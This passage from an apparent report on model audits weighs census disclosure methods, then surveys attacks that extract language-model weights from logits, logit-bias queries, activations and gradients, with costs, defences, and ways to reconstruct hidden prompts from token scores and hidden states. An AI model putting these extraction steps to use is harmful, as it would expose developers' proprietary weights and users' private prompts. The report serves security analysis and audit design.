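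Research is largely exempt. Scholars can apply to work with confidential records in secure federal research centres, and may still protect their results with noise if they state that the views are their own. Bureau staff may do the same in conference papers and journal articles. Jarosz and colleagues expect more researchers to depend on the research centres as public data become less detailed, but small institutions and rural communities may struggle with the cost.

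As of September 2026, the ban was still in force and the Bureau had not published a complete list of the products it affects. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the evidence behind the order and the lack of consultation. The Bureau's leaders had not explained how they would measure the combined risk from many coarsened tables, now that they could no longer add up privacy losses against a budget.

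### Who bears the error and who bears the risk

Mathematics can show how much a set of tables reveals, and experiments can show how well a given attack works. Neither can determine how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it, and each method distributes the burden differently:

| Method | Who gets less accurate or less detailed data | Who remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping | Mainly small blocks and users interested in unusual households | Unusual residents whose households stayed in place |
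| Measured noise | Small places and small groups | Everyone, within the limit set by the budget, apart from what the exact totals reveal |
| Coarsening and suppression | Small places and small groups, which may get no figures at all | Anyone whose record follows from a combination of totals |

Both sides have blurred this distinction. Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, a research and advocacy group, argues that the Bureau's staff long presented the choice of ε as a technical matter, although it determined how much risk people had to accept. The Department made the opposite mistake. Officials are entitled to put accuracy first, but several statisticians at the conference objected that banning a method is a technical decision. The Department has published no comparison that answers the factual question of whether coarsened tables are more accurate than noisy ones that protect people equally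 well.

A developer deciding how precisely to report a model's internals to auditors would face the same problem. Tests can show what a given level of precision reveals, but the developer, its auditors or a regulator must still decide how much exposure to accept and which audit findings to give up to limit it.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of the factual claims about the census. The trial data planned for 2027 will include a simulated version of the unprotected census file, so researchers can measure how much the new methods reduce accuracy and how much protection they provide.

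## What token scores reveal about the output layer

Each logit is a sum of the output layer's secret weights multiplied by hidden-state values, which are also secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, nevertheless recovered the output layers of several models, apart from one unknown transformation. They tested open models first and then models that OpenAI was selling at the time.

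### Why logits give the layer away

A model's vocabulary is much larger than its width *d*, the length of its hidden states. Meta's LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. It computes 32,000 logits from 4,096 numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently.

A made-up model with four tokens and a width of two shows what follows from this:

| Token | Secret weights | Logit for prompt 1, hidden state (1, 0) | Logit for prompt 2, hidden state (1, 2) | Logit for prompt 3, hidden state (1, 4) |
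|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| C | (3, 2) | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| D | (3, 1) | 3 | 5 | 7 |

An attacker sees only the twelve logits. The list of logits for prompt 3 is twice the list for prompt 2 minus the list for prompt 1, so it adds nothing. Further prompts wouldn't either, because every hidden state of two numbers is a combination of (1, 0) and (1, 2). The attacker counts two independent lists and learns that the model's width is two.

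The same argument works at any size. If the attacker places the logits for *n* prompts side by side in a matrix *Q*, with one column per prompt, then

*Q* = *WH*, and so rank(*Q*) ≤ *d*

Here *W* is the output layer, and the columns of *H* are the unknown hidden states. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns. Carlini and colleagues prove that *Q* has rank *d* if *W* and *H* both have rank *d*. That condition is very likely to hold once the attacker has tried at least *d* different prompts.

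The logits also provide a substitute for *W*. In the example, the attacker can use the first two lists as if they were weights, which gives (2, 4) for A, (1, 3) for B, (3, 7) for C and (3, 5) for D. With made-up hidden states of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2) for the three prompts, these weights reproduce all twelve logits. They are the true weights multiplied by a matrix *G* that the attacker doesn't know:

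recovered layer = *WG*

Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can recover a transformer's output layer, *W*, exactly from its logits, because versions of the model with different output layers would produce the same logits. An attacker can recover *W* only up to multiplication by an unknown *d* × *d* matrix, *G*, where *d* is the model's hidden dimension. In LLaMA 7B, the output layer has 131 million weights and *G* has about 17 million unknown entries, so the attacker still learns most of what there is to know about the layer.

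Real logits contain small rounding errors, which make every list look slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how much the lists vary in each independent direction. The first *d* measurements, called singular values, are large and the rest are close to zero, so the position of the sharpest drop gives *d*. The same calculation also yields *WG*, and is more precise if the attacker collects extra lists.

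They tested the method on six open models, from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA 65B. For five of them, the estimated width was correct or off by one. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because the model's hidden states varied in only 757 directions at the numerical precision used in the test. They then found the *G* that best aligned each recovered layer with the true one. After alignment, the typical error in a weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for random weights. Storing each of LLaMA 7B's weights in only 8 or 4 bits did not meaningfully change how easily they found its width.

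### Getting logits from a commercial interface

Carlini and colleagues knew of no company whose interface gave customers full lists of logits. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias of up to 100 to the logits of chosen tokens, making the model more likely to pick them. Customers could combine these two features to recover the full list of logits.

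Suppose the most likely next token is "the", and an attacker wants to know the logit of "zebra". The attacker gives "zebra" a bias of 100, which pushes it into the top five, and sees that its log-probability is now 91 higher than that of "the". Subtracting the bias shows that the logit of "zebra" is 9 below that of "the". One query can cover four tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries for each prompt.

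The queries were short and cheap. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
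| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the gpt-3.5 models' widths. The researchers did not extract the output layers of the last three models, in order to protect the weights.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) made the same discovery in parallel and did publish an estimate, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They analyzed nearly 6,000 lists of token probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed a true width of 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and faulty lists would have made the width look larger. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so a competitor could also have guessed the model's size.

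Carlini and colleagues had warned the affected companies in December 2023. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited how customers could combine token biases and log-probabilities in one query, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered token biases, so its models were not vulnerable.

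The attack remained possible because an attacker can use biases to find logits even when the interface returns only the chosen token. The attacker can raise the bias on "zebra" until the model picks it instead of "the". The bias at which the choice changes is the difference between the two logits. The best version Carlini and colleagues tried took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when they could see log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues add that once somebody has collected *d* full lists of logits, anyone with those lists can work out a complete new list from about *d* of its logits.

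Customers now have fewer ways to learn about the output layer from token scores. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues note in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) that providers have removed the queries used in the 2024 attack from their major models, and *JudgeStealer* (2026) reports that most interfaces return only text.

An auditor who received the full logits with every token would need neither biases nor thousands of queries per prompt. Each token of a reply has its own hidden state and list of logits, so a few replies from LLaMA 7B totaling slightly more than 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, should be enough to recover *WG*.

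### How much of the model this is

LLaMA 7B's output layer has 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), or 2% of the model's 6.7 billion. In LLaMA 65B, the layer has 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. The share is larger in small models because the vocabulary doesn't shrink in proportion. Some models use the same table for the embedding and the output layer, so an attacker who recovered one would have the other.

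Along with *WG*, the attacker obtains the final hidden states, transformed by the inverse of *G*, but can't use the same attack to work out how earlier layers produced them. The attack depends on the output layer being a plain matrix multiplication, and the earlier layers also contain nonlinear functions such as ReLU. Even one such function would defeat the method, according to the researchers' blog post. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) does recover weights from inside a model, but only by choosing the inputs to a feedforward part and reading its outputs, which logits don't allow.

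The output layer cannot function as a language model by itself because it needs hidden states as input. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it, but they considered the result important because nobody had previously extracted any precise information about the weights of a deployed transformer. *From Models to Services* (2026), a November survey of attacks on hosted models, still lists their method alongside distillation.

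Logits also have a structure that extends beyond the output layer. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) examines logits across many combinations of prompts and continuations and gives an algorithm that learns a simplified model from them. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) develops the theory behind this approach. Both papers are about imitating a model's behaviour rather than recovering its weights.

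### Narrowing down the unknown transformation

An attacker can learn more about *G* because nearly all current models rescale each hidden state to a fixed length just before the output layer. The hidden states therefore lie on a sphere, which the output layer stretches into a many-dimensional ellipse. An attacker who works out the shape of the ellipse can determine *G* except for a rotation. Rotating the hidden states is one of the symmetries that no output can reveal, so the attacker would recover the output layer fully, up to symmetries.

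Carlini and colleagues described this method, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated its cost in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025). The method requires about *d*²/2 lists instead of *d*. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting them would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a width of 8,192, the estimate was $16 million.

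These prices are for an interface that reveals only a few scores per query. An auditor with full logits would need about 34 million tokens of output from the largest of these models, which a big automated audit might produce anyway. The calculation would then be the main obstacle. The work grows with *d*⁶, so doubling the width multiplies it by 64. Finlayson and colleagues succeeded with a model of width 64, but estimated from smaller tests that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors. A much larger computer would be faster, though memory needs also grow steeply, and nobody has ruled out a quicker method.

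An attacker also can't determine the overall level of the logits, a constant added to every logit, from log-probabilities. In exact arithmetic, token biases can't reveal it either. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) showed that rounding can expose it.

Computers store such numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so they round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and chooses token A in a tie. A user gives A a bias of 1.00 and B a bias of 2.04:

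| Original logits of A and B | After adding the biases | After rounding | Chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.00 and 8.00 | 10.00 and 10.04 | 10.0 and 10.0 | A |
| 8.90 and 7.90 | 9.90 and 9.94 | 9.90 and 9.94 | B |

The original logits differ by 1 in both rows, so the probabilities are the same too, but the user can tell from the chosen token which pair of logits the model computed. By repeating such tests, Chen and Gong can find the exact logits of two tokens in at most 52 queries if they know the approximate range.

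They tried the method on 11 open models and three popular programs for running models, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. When they also had to search for the range, the method took about 119 queries on average and succeeded in all 384 trials with these programs. They then recovered the whole output layer of a toy model with a 512-token vocabulary and a width of 64 from its chosen tokens alone. This took about 1.4 million choices, or roughly 27 per logit. At the same rate, LLaMA 7B's output layer would take about 3.6 billion choices.

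Only about 2% of those choices went to finding the overall level. The rest went to measuring differences between logits, which earlier methods could already do. Knowing the level doesn't help anyone who wants a working copy, because a layer that produces the right differences produces the right probabilities. The experiment is more useful as a warning that a limit proved for exact arithmetic may not hold for the software that runs the model.

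The leak is easy to fix. If the program subtracts the largest logit from all the others before it adds any biases, rounding can no longer expose their overall level. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed all 2,578 differences in the chosen tokens that had revealed the level. It didn't change the chosen token in any of 9,216 trials with random biases. Chen and Gong ran the attack only on servers they controlled, where the logits stayed the same from one query to the next. On a busy commercial service, the logits may vary slightly, which would make the attack harder.

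### What an auditor can learn from token scores

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) points out that *d* + 1 log-probabilities are generally enough to work out the final hidden state, apart from an unknown linear transformation. That transformation makes little difference to a simple lie detector that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, because training can adjust the weights to compensate. An auditor with enough scores per token could therefore build such a detector without access to activations. This could be valuable, since Goyal and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of hidden states for lie detection came from the layer closest to the output, although they didn't test detectors built from token scores.

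A developer gains little by refusing to show final hidden states to an auditor who already has full logits. However, giving the auditor both would reveal more than either alone. With *d* independent hidden states and their logits, the auditor could solve *Q* = *WH* for *W*, with no unknown transformation left. Dinur and Nissim studied this situation, in which the attacker knows what goes into each sum.

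Logits can also show whether a developer has changed the model, and Finlayson and colleagues' 2024 paper explains how to interpret the changes. If a model's logits for a prompt change but remain combinations of the same *d* lists, the developer may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained some of the earlier layers. If they are no longer combinations of those lists, the output layer has changed. An auditor could use this to check whether the model on sale is the one that passed the audit.

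A dishonest developer could defeat this check by adjusting another model's logits to fit the expected pattern. The ellipse is much harder to fake. Finlayson and colleagues suggested in 2025 that developers could give its details to a trusted third party, who could later check whether a disputed output came from the model. This would give the third party the developer's output layer up to a rotation. The ellipse check would identify the model but not the prompt, so it wouldn't expose a developer who answered an auditor's question with the model's response to a different question.

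Auditors may also be able to investigate training data. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) shows that someone with logits can calculate gradients for the output layer, again up to an unknown transformation, and uses these gradients to test whether a text was in the training data.

Token scores can also expose private text. Nazir and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the log-probabilities of the replies. It recovered 51% of the test prompts given to Llama 2 Chat word for word, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. This matters little when auditors write their own prompts, but a developer that removes customers' messages from its records before sharing them should also remove the token scores.

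Full logits show an auditor which final hidden state the model reached, but not how the earlier layers produced it. They also don't let the auditor steer the model.

### Restrictions that cost an audit little

Many tests require only a few scores. *RBCorr* (2026), a method for correcting a model's bias towards particular answers, uses the log-probabilities of two to four answer options, such as "Yes" and "No" or the letters A to D. The auditor and developer could agree on a short list of answer tokens before the audit. The scores would then depend on only those few rows of the output layer, however many prompts the auditor tried. In LLaMA 7B, ten tokens would account for 10 of 32,000 rows. The developer could also report the log-probability of each token the model produced, which is one number per token.

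Letting the auditor choose new tokens for every prompt is riskier, but limiting the number of scores per prompt still helps. In the four-token example, C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's. An auditor who sees all three for each prompt will notice this, but one who sees only two logits per prompt can't find such a rule, because two numbers in the hidden state can produce any pair of logits. Likewise, the exact method fails on a real model if the auditor receives fewer than *d* scores per prompt.

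Such a limit is only a partial defence. With enough prompts, an auditor could estimate how strongly the logits of each pair of tokens rise and fall together, and those estimates would gradually reveal the same structure. LLaMA 7B has about half a billion token pairs, and the auditor would need many measurements of each. The developer should therefore also limit the total number of scores.

Carlini and colleagues considered a limit per prompt for ordinary customers and saw several drawbacks. The developer would have to record everyone's queries and combine them, in case one person used several accounts, and the limit itself could reveal the model's width, *d*. These problems are much smaller with a few known auditors, and the developer can set the limit far below *d*.

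Removing token biases would also have little effect on most audits. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this would be effective, because they knew of no way to get full lists of token scores without biases. Customers would lose more, since biases let them block unwanted words or adapt a closed model to a task, as *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) does. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing biases with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of these uses. But removing biases won't help if an auditor can request any token's score, because they could then go through the whole vocabulary one token at a time.

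Adding noise to the scores is less suitable for audits. Fresh noise on every query fails because an attacker can average it out, as Diffix's designers had foreseen. Boyle and colleagues instead generate the noise from a secret key and the model's hidden state, so a repeated prompt gets the same noise. They tested this on Mistral 7B, which has a width of 4,096, by adding a constant to half of the logits. The width was still obvious from 10,000 prompts with a constant of 0.1, but no longer visible with a constant of 1. However, adding 1 to a logit multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7, which could badly mislead an auditor who wanted to know how close the model came to giving a harmful answer.

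Boyle and colleagues prefer the version that first distorts the logits without changing their order, then adds noise. The model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 57.8% to 56.6%, but about half of the probability moved to different tokens. That may be acceptable to a company that sells text, but it makes the scores nearly useless as evidence. As *JudgeStealer* points out, a developer could change only the reported scores and leave the text alone, but that wouldn't help an auditor who needs the scores. More data might also weaken the protection. Boyle and colleagues think simple added noise may be vulnerable to clever averaging, and an auditor could collect far more than 10,000 lists.

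Some audits will still need full logits, for example to check whether the developer has replaced the model. A developer that provides them should assume the auditor can recover the output layer. It may reasonably accept this for a large model, where that layer is 1% or 2% of the weights. It should worry more about auditors or thieves using the logits to train a copy of the model. Carlini and colleagues left open whether recovering weights from an interface is any more dangerous than training such a copy.

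## What activations and gradients reveal about the inner layers

An auditor who sees only logits can't fully separate the output layer from the hidden states that feed it, because both are unknown. Activations remove this difficulty in the inner layers. Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices that turn one list of numbers into another, and an auditor who sees both lists can solve for the matrix.

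### Solving for one matrix

Suppose a hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the two numbers in a hidden state. For the hidden state (1, 1) the sum is 5, and for (1, 2) it is 8. Raising the second number by 1 raised the sum by 3, so the second weight is 3 and the first is 2. A third hidden state, (2, 3), is the sum of the first two, so it would add no information, but the auditor could use it to check that the result is 13.

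For a whole matrix *W*, the auditor places the inputs from many token positions side by side in a matrix *X*, and the results in a matrix *Y*. Then

*Y* = *WX*, and so *W* = *YX*ᵀ(*XX*ᵀ)⁻¹

This method, called least squares, gives *W* exactly once the auditor has as many independent inputs as there are numbers in each input. The solution variability, in the census study's terms, is then zero, and the auditor can confirm *W* by using it to predict the results at new positions.

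In LLaMA 7B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and each feedforward part has 11,008 hidden units, so a matrix between them has about 45 million weights. To recover the matrix, the auditor needs 4,096 independent token positions, or about 3,000 words of text. Each position discloses 4,096 + 11,008 = 15,104 numbers, for a total of about 62 million. These figures and those in the table are calculated from the model's dimensions, not measured in experiments.

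| Matrices in one layer of LLaMA 7B | Weights in each | Positions needed | Numbers disclosed for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four attention matrices | 17 million | 4,096 | 34 million |
| Two feedforward matrices that read the hidden state | 45 million | 4,096 | 62 million |
| One feedforward matrix that writes to the hidden state | 45 million | 11,008 | 166 million |

The same text passes through all 32 layers, so 11,008 tokens, or about 8,000 words, could be enough to recover every matrix in every layer. The record would contain about 15 billion numbers, a little more than twice the model's 6.7 billion weights. The model also rescales each hidden state before using it, with a few thousand secret factors per layer. The auditor can't separate these factors from the matrix that follows, but doesn't need to, because a matrix that includes them produces the same output.

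Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this kind of recovery on two small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*. They studied systems in which a company runs a secret model on a customer's encrypted text. Encryption makes the nonlinear steps very slow, so some designs reveal the activations to the customer, whose computer does those steps. The customer then sees the input and output of every weight matrix. Li and colleagues report that limiting the number of queries had already failed to protect the weights.

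Designers of later systems therefore shuffled each list of activations at random before showing it. A list of only 100 numbers has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, too many to guess the right one, but shuffling doesn't change the numbers. If two nearly identical inputs give the shuffled lists (0.31, −1.20, 2.05) and (2.04, 0.30, −1.21), anyone can match the entries by their values. Li and colleagues matched the lists this way and then solved for the weights, for about $1 in queries. The recovered matrices had their rows and columns in a different order from the originals, which doesn't change what the model computes.

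### Rounded numbers and partial views

Rounding the activations protects the weights less than one might expect. Suppose the auditor sees exact hidden states, whose entries vary independently and have a typical size of 1, but sees the results only to the nearest whole number. With weights of about 0.02, most results would be reported as a whole number from −3 to 3. The rounding error is typically 0.29, and with *n* positions the error in each recovered weight is about

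0.29 / √(*n* − 4,096)

The error is 23% of a typical weight with 8,192 positions and falls to 1.4% with a million, which a large automated audit could easily supply. It falls because the individual errors average out, as they did in the attack on Australia's census tool. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so the auditor would learn some combinations of weights less accurately than these figures suggest. Rounding the hidden states too would pull the estimates towards zero, but an auditor who knows the rounding rule can largely correct for that.

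Limiting the number of positions works better. With 1,000 independent positions, the auditor learns what the matrix does to hidden states that are combinations of those 1,000, and nothing about the other 3,096 directions. The protection is incomplete because the directions that ordinary text uses most may be among the first the auditor sees. The developer also has to count positions across all sessions and all auditors who might pool their records.

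Restricting the auditor to a few fixed weighted sums of the 11,008 results gives a firmer bound. If the interface reports only ten such sums, the auditor can learn at most 10 × 4,096 = 40,960 numbers about the matrix, or 0.09% of its size, no matter how much text they run through the model. An auditor who could choose new sums for every prompt could eventually recover the whole matrix.

It also matters which intermediate numbers the interface exposes. In LLaMA's feedforward part, two matrices each produce 11,008 numbers. The model applies a smooth function called SiLU to the first list and multiplies the two lists entry by entry. An auditor who sees both lists before this step can use least squares to find the weights. An auditor who sees only the products has a harder, nonlinear problem with 8,192 unknown weights for each hidden unit, but can still treat each unit separately.

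Attention patterns also reveal weights when the auditor has the hidden states as well. In a standard attention head, suppose the hidden states at positions *i*, *j* and *k*, after rescaling, are *x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ and *x*ₖ. If token *i* gives attention *a*ⱼ to token *j* and *a*ₖ to token *k*, then

log(*a*ⱼ / *a*ₖ) = *x*ᵢᵀ*S*(*x*ⱼ − *x*ₖ)

The matrix *S* combines two of the head's matrices, which turn hidden states into "queries" and "keys". Each ratio gives the auditor one linear equation about *S*. The auditor can't recover the original two matrices from *S*, but any two matrices whose product is *S* produce the same attention. In many current models, the relation also depends on the distance between the tokens, which adds unknowns. The attention pattern contains no information about the head's other two matrices, which determine what the head passes on.

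### When only the hidden states between layers are visible

An interface could show only the hidden states before and after a layer and hide everything inside it. One layer of LLaMA 7B has about 202 million weights, and each position gives the auditor 4,096 equations, so about 49,000 positions would give as many equations as unknowns. But least squares can't solve these equations, because they multiply unknown weights together and pass them through nonlinear functions. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that, for deep networks in general, numerical outputs narrow down the weights but don't turn exact recovery into an ordinary regression.

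Giving the auditor a few more activations makes part of the problem linear again, because each layer adds its attention and feedforward results to the hidden state. If the auditor also sees the outputs of the attention heads and the products in the feedforward part, a total of 15,104 numbers per position, least squares on about 15,000 positions recovers the two matrices whose outputs are added to the hidden state.

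Letting auditors write hidden states changes the problem much more than giving them a longer record does. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (3 December 2026), Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered complete transformer layers by feeding them chosen vectors and reading only the output for the last token. They first worked out the combined effect of all the attention heads, using inputs that make the unknown attention weights cancel or become predictable. This let them calculate the inputs to the feedforward part and recover it. They then separated the individual heads and adjusted all the weights together to fit the layer's outputs.

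All 72 of Zheng and colleagues' runs succeeded. The largest layer had just over a million weights and took about 268,000 queries to recover in most number formats. On new inputs, the recovered layers' outputs differed from the originals' by at most 0.11% in one common 16-bit format and 0.82% in another, so the rounding that language models normally use did not stop the attack. The layers had random weights and no information about token positions, and the researchers leave trained models, position information and several connected layers to future work.

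Their formula gives about 11 million queries for a layer with LLaMA 7B's dimensions. That layer is almost 200 times as large as any they tested, and the calculations might fail at that size. But an auditor who can overwrite one hidden state and read the next has the kind of access that the attack assumes, and could apply it to each layer separately. The "steerable endpoints" that Apollo Research requests could provide this access if they accept arbitrary vectors, but not if they only add vectors from a short agreed list.

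Attacks on trained weights have so far covered only parts of a layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) tests an attack that uses chosen inputs on feedforward blocks taken from small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The attack compares the output for each input *x* with the output for −*x*, which helps separate the two matrices whose results the model multiplies together. For a whole feedforward block from Gemma, with about 24 million weights, the recovered version's outputs had a median error of 0.5%, and about 60% of the larger weights matched the stored values exactly.

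The Gemma test used very precise arithmetic. Four tests with less precise formats had median errors of 0.3% to 4.6%, and none recovered every stored weight. Shi and Fu needed about 28 million queries for each of three Qwen layers, even though they recovered only an eighth of the outputs. An auditor who could see the activations inside the feedforward part would need a few thousand tokens of ordinary text.

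### What gradients add

A gradient with respect to an input can contain the weights themselves. If a matrix computes *y* = *Wx*, the gradient of one entry of *y* with respect to *x* is the corresponding row of *W*. An auditor who could request this gradient for each of LLaMA's 11,008 hidden units, before any nonlinear step, would receive the whole 45-million-weight matrix one row at a time, without having to solve for it.

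Gradients taken across nonlinear functions need some interpretation. The small network used earlier, *f*(*x*) = 3·ReLU(2*x*) + 5·ReLU(*x* − 1), shows how this works:

| Range of *x* | Gradient of *f* | Active hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0 | None |
| Between 0 and 1 | 6 | First |
| Above 1 | 11 | Both |

The gradient jumps by 6 at *x* = 0 and by 5 at *x* = 1. An attacker who finds these jumps can build 6·ReLU(*x*) + 5·ReLU(*x* − 1), which gives the same output as the original for every *x*. If the input is a list of numbers, each jump reveals all of a unit's incoming weights, up to a scaling factor. According to Carlini and colleagues, Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that someone with access to gradients can steal a nearly exact equivalent of a ReLU network with two layers of weights.

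When software works backwards through a deep model, each matrix passes gradients on by a similar rule to the one it uses for activations:

gradient at the input = *W*ᵀ × gradient at the output

An auditor who sees the gradients on both sides of a matrix can solve for it by least squares, even without activations. For the matrix that leads into LLaMA's hidden units, this takes 11,008 independent gradients, instead of the 4,096 positions needed with activations. If the auditor sees gradients only at the model's input, each one combines the effects of every layer. Each still limits what the weights could be, but Milli and colleagues' method doesn't separate a transformer's layers.

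A gradient with respect to the weights has a different form. For one token position it is

gradient for *W* = *gx*ᵀ

where *x* is the input to the matrix and *g* is the gradient at its output, often called the error signal. If *x* = (3, 1) and *g* = (2, −1), the gradient for *W* has the rows (6, 2) and (−3, −1). *W* itself doesn't appear, but anyone can recover *x* and *g* from these rows, except for a scaling factor. Weight gradients for single tokens across all layers would therefore give away activations and error signals throughout the model, and with them much of what an attacker needs to solve for the weights. A gradient summed over a long text mixes these products together and is harder to take apart. Either way, a full weight gradient is as long as the model, so a developer could hardly hand over many by accident.

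### Extraction from outputs alone

An auditor who can choose inputs freely and see precise outputs can estimate gradients without being given them. In the small network, *f*(1.50) = 11.50 and *f*(1.51) = 11.61. Dividing the difference by 0.01 gives the gradient, 11. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, an auditor would need 4,097 outputs to estimate one gradient this way. Rounding causes much larger errors with this method than with least squares, because dividing by a small step magnifies them. If each output could be off by 0.005, the estimated gradient could be off by 1.

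Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used this approach in 2020 to extract ReLU networks from their outputs. According to Shi and Fu, the three searched for inputs at which a single hidden unit switches on or off and measured how the slope changed there. Determining which side of the switching point each unit was active on required a search that took exponential time. Canales-Martínez and colleagues later replaced that search with a much faster one and extracted a network with 1.2 million weights.

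These attacks relied on exact numerical outputs. By 2025, another attack needed only the network's final classification, such as "dog" or "car", and ran in polynomial time, so its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the network (International Association for Cryptologic Research [IACR], 2025). Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extended extraction to GELU, SiLU and other smooth functions that modern models use in place of ReLU.

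In 2024 Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why such methods did not work on commercial language models. Newer attacks have weakened several of them, and an auditor with deep access would not face all of the rest:

| Obstacle in 2024 | Position in December 2026 | For an auditor who can read and write hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Users enter tokens, so they can't change the input slightly | Still protects models from customers | Removed, because the auditor can change a hidden state by any amount |
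| Models use functions other than ReLU | Several methods handle them | The same methods apply |
| Attention, rescaling and the addition of each part's result to the hidden state complicate the equations | Zheng and colleagues handle them in single layers with random weights | Easier, because the auditor can isolate each layer |
| Models are far larger than any network extracted so far | Still a major obstacle: whole layers of about 1 million weights, feedforward parts of about 24 million | Smaller, because the auditor can attack one layer at a time |
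| Interfaces report outputs with limited precision | 16-bit arithmetic no longer stops the attack on a single layer | Depends on how precisely the interface reports hidden states |

Researchers have also begun to attack several layers at once. Lin and colleagues published a method in November 2026 that, according to Zheng and colleagues, recovers small artificial transformers with more than one layer. It needs the final hidden states for every token, and its tests used far more precise arithmetic than commercial models do. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that an attacker can recover attention weights from chosen inputs, but describes its setting as simplified and without immediate implications. None of these methods lets a customer who only sends and receives text recover the inner layers of a commercial model.

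### Whether the evidence supports the warning about weights

Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use activations and gradients to recover a model's internal parameters, its embedding layers "or even weights". They cite one paper for each. Milli and colleagues' paper concerns small ReLU networks and gradients. Carlini and colleagues' attack recovers the output layer from token scores, without activations or gradients.

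*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that recovered weights, but far fewer than a whole model's. The attack targeted text classifiers that a company might build by adding one secret layer to BERT, a public language model. One classifier judged whether a text was positive or negative, and its secret layer had 1,536 weights (two rows of 768) plus two constants.

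The attackers ran the public part of the model themselves, so they knew the exact inputs to the secret last layer and could solve for its weights by least squares. With at most 1,536 queries, their copies agreed with the originals on every test input. When the company had also secretly retrained the public part, the attackers no longer knew those inputs exactly, and this method reached at most 82% agreement. The paper shows how to recover a secret last layer on top of a known model without using activations or gradients from the secret model.

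The warning is still right about activations. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' method works on any matrix whose inputs and outputs the attacker knows, and activations provide both for the inner layers. Li and colleagues' experiment is better evidence, since they recovered inner weights from activations that someone had tried to disguise. The evidence for gradients comes from small networks and the mathematics of single matrices. None of these experiments used gradients to extract a large transformer.

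Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also found that their attack worked better with ordinary text than with random text, so its queries looked like legitimate use. The queries of an auditor who collected activations would look legitimate too. A developer therefore couldn't rely on spotting suspicious prompts and would have to limit what the interface returns.

### Recovering the text behind a hidden state

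Hidden states can also expose the text that produced them. In a model that writes from left to right, the hidden state for the first token depends only on that token. An auditor who can run the model can try each of LLaMA's 32,000 tokens as the first token until the hidden state matches, then keep that token and search for the second in the same way. Recovering a 500-token message would take at most 16 million trials, whereas testing every possible message would take up to 32,000⁵⁰⁰. The search works as long as the interface reports hidden states precisely enough to tell the candidates apart.

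Someone who can't run the model could train another model to guess the text, as Nazir and colleagues did with log-probabilities. Anyone with the hidden states and the output layer could calculate those log-probabilities and use the same method.

An auditor studying how a model behaves in real use might ask for activations from customers' conversations. The developer should protect those activations as carefully as the conversations themselves. To remove customers' names, the developer would have to delete them from the transcripts and run the model again on the edited text, because activations from the original text could still reveal them.

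## What the results of interpretability tools give away

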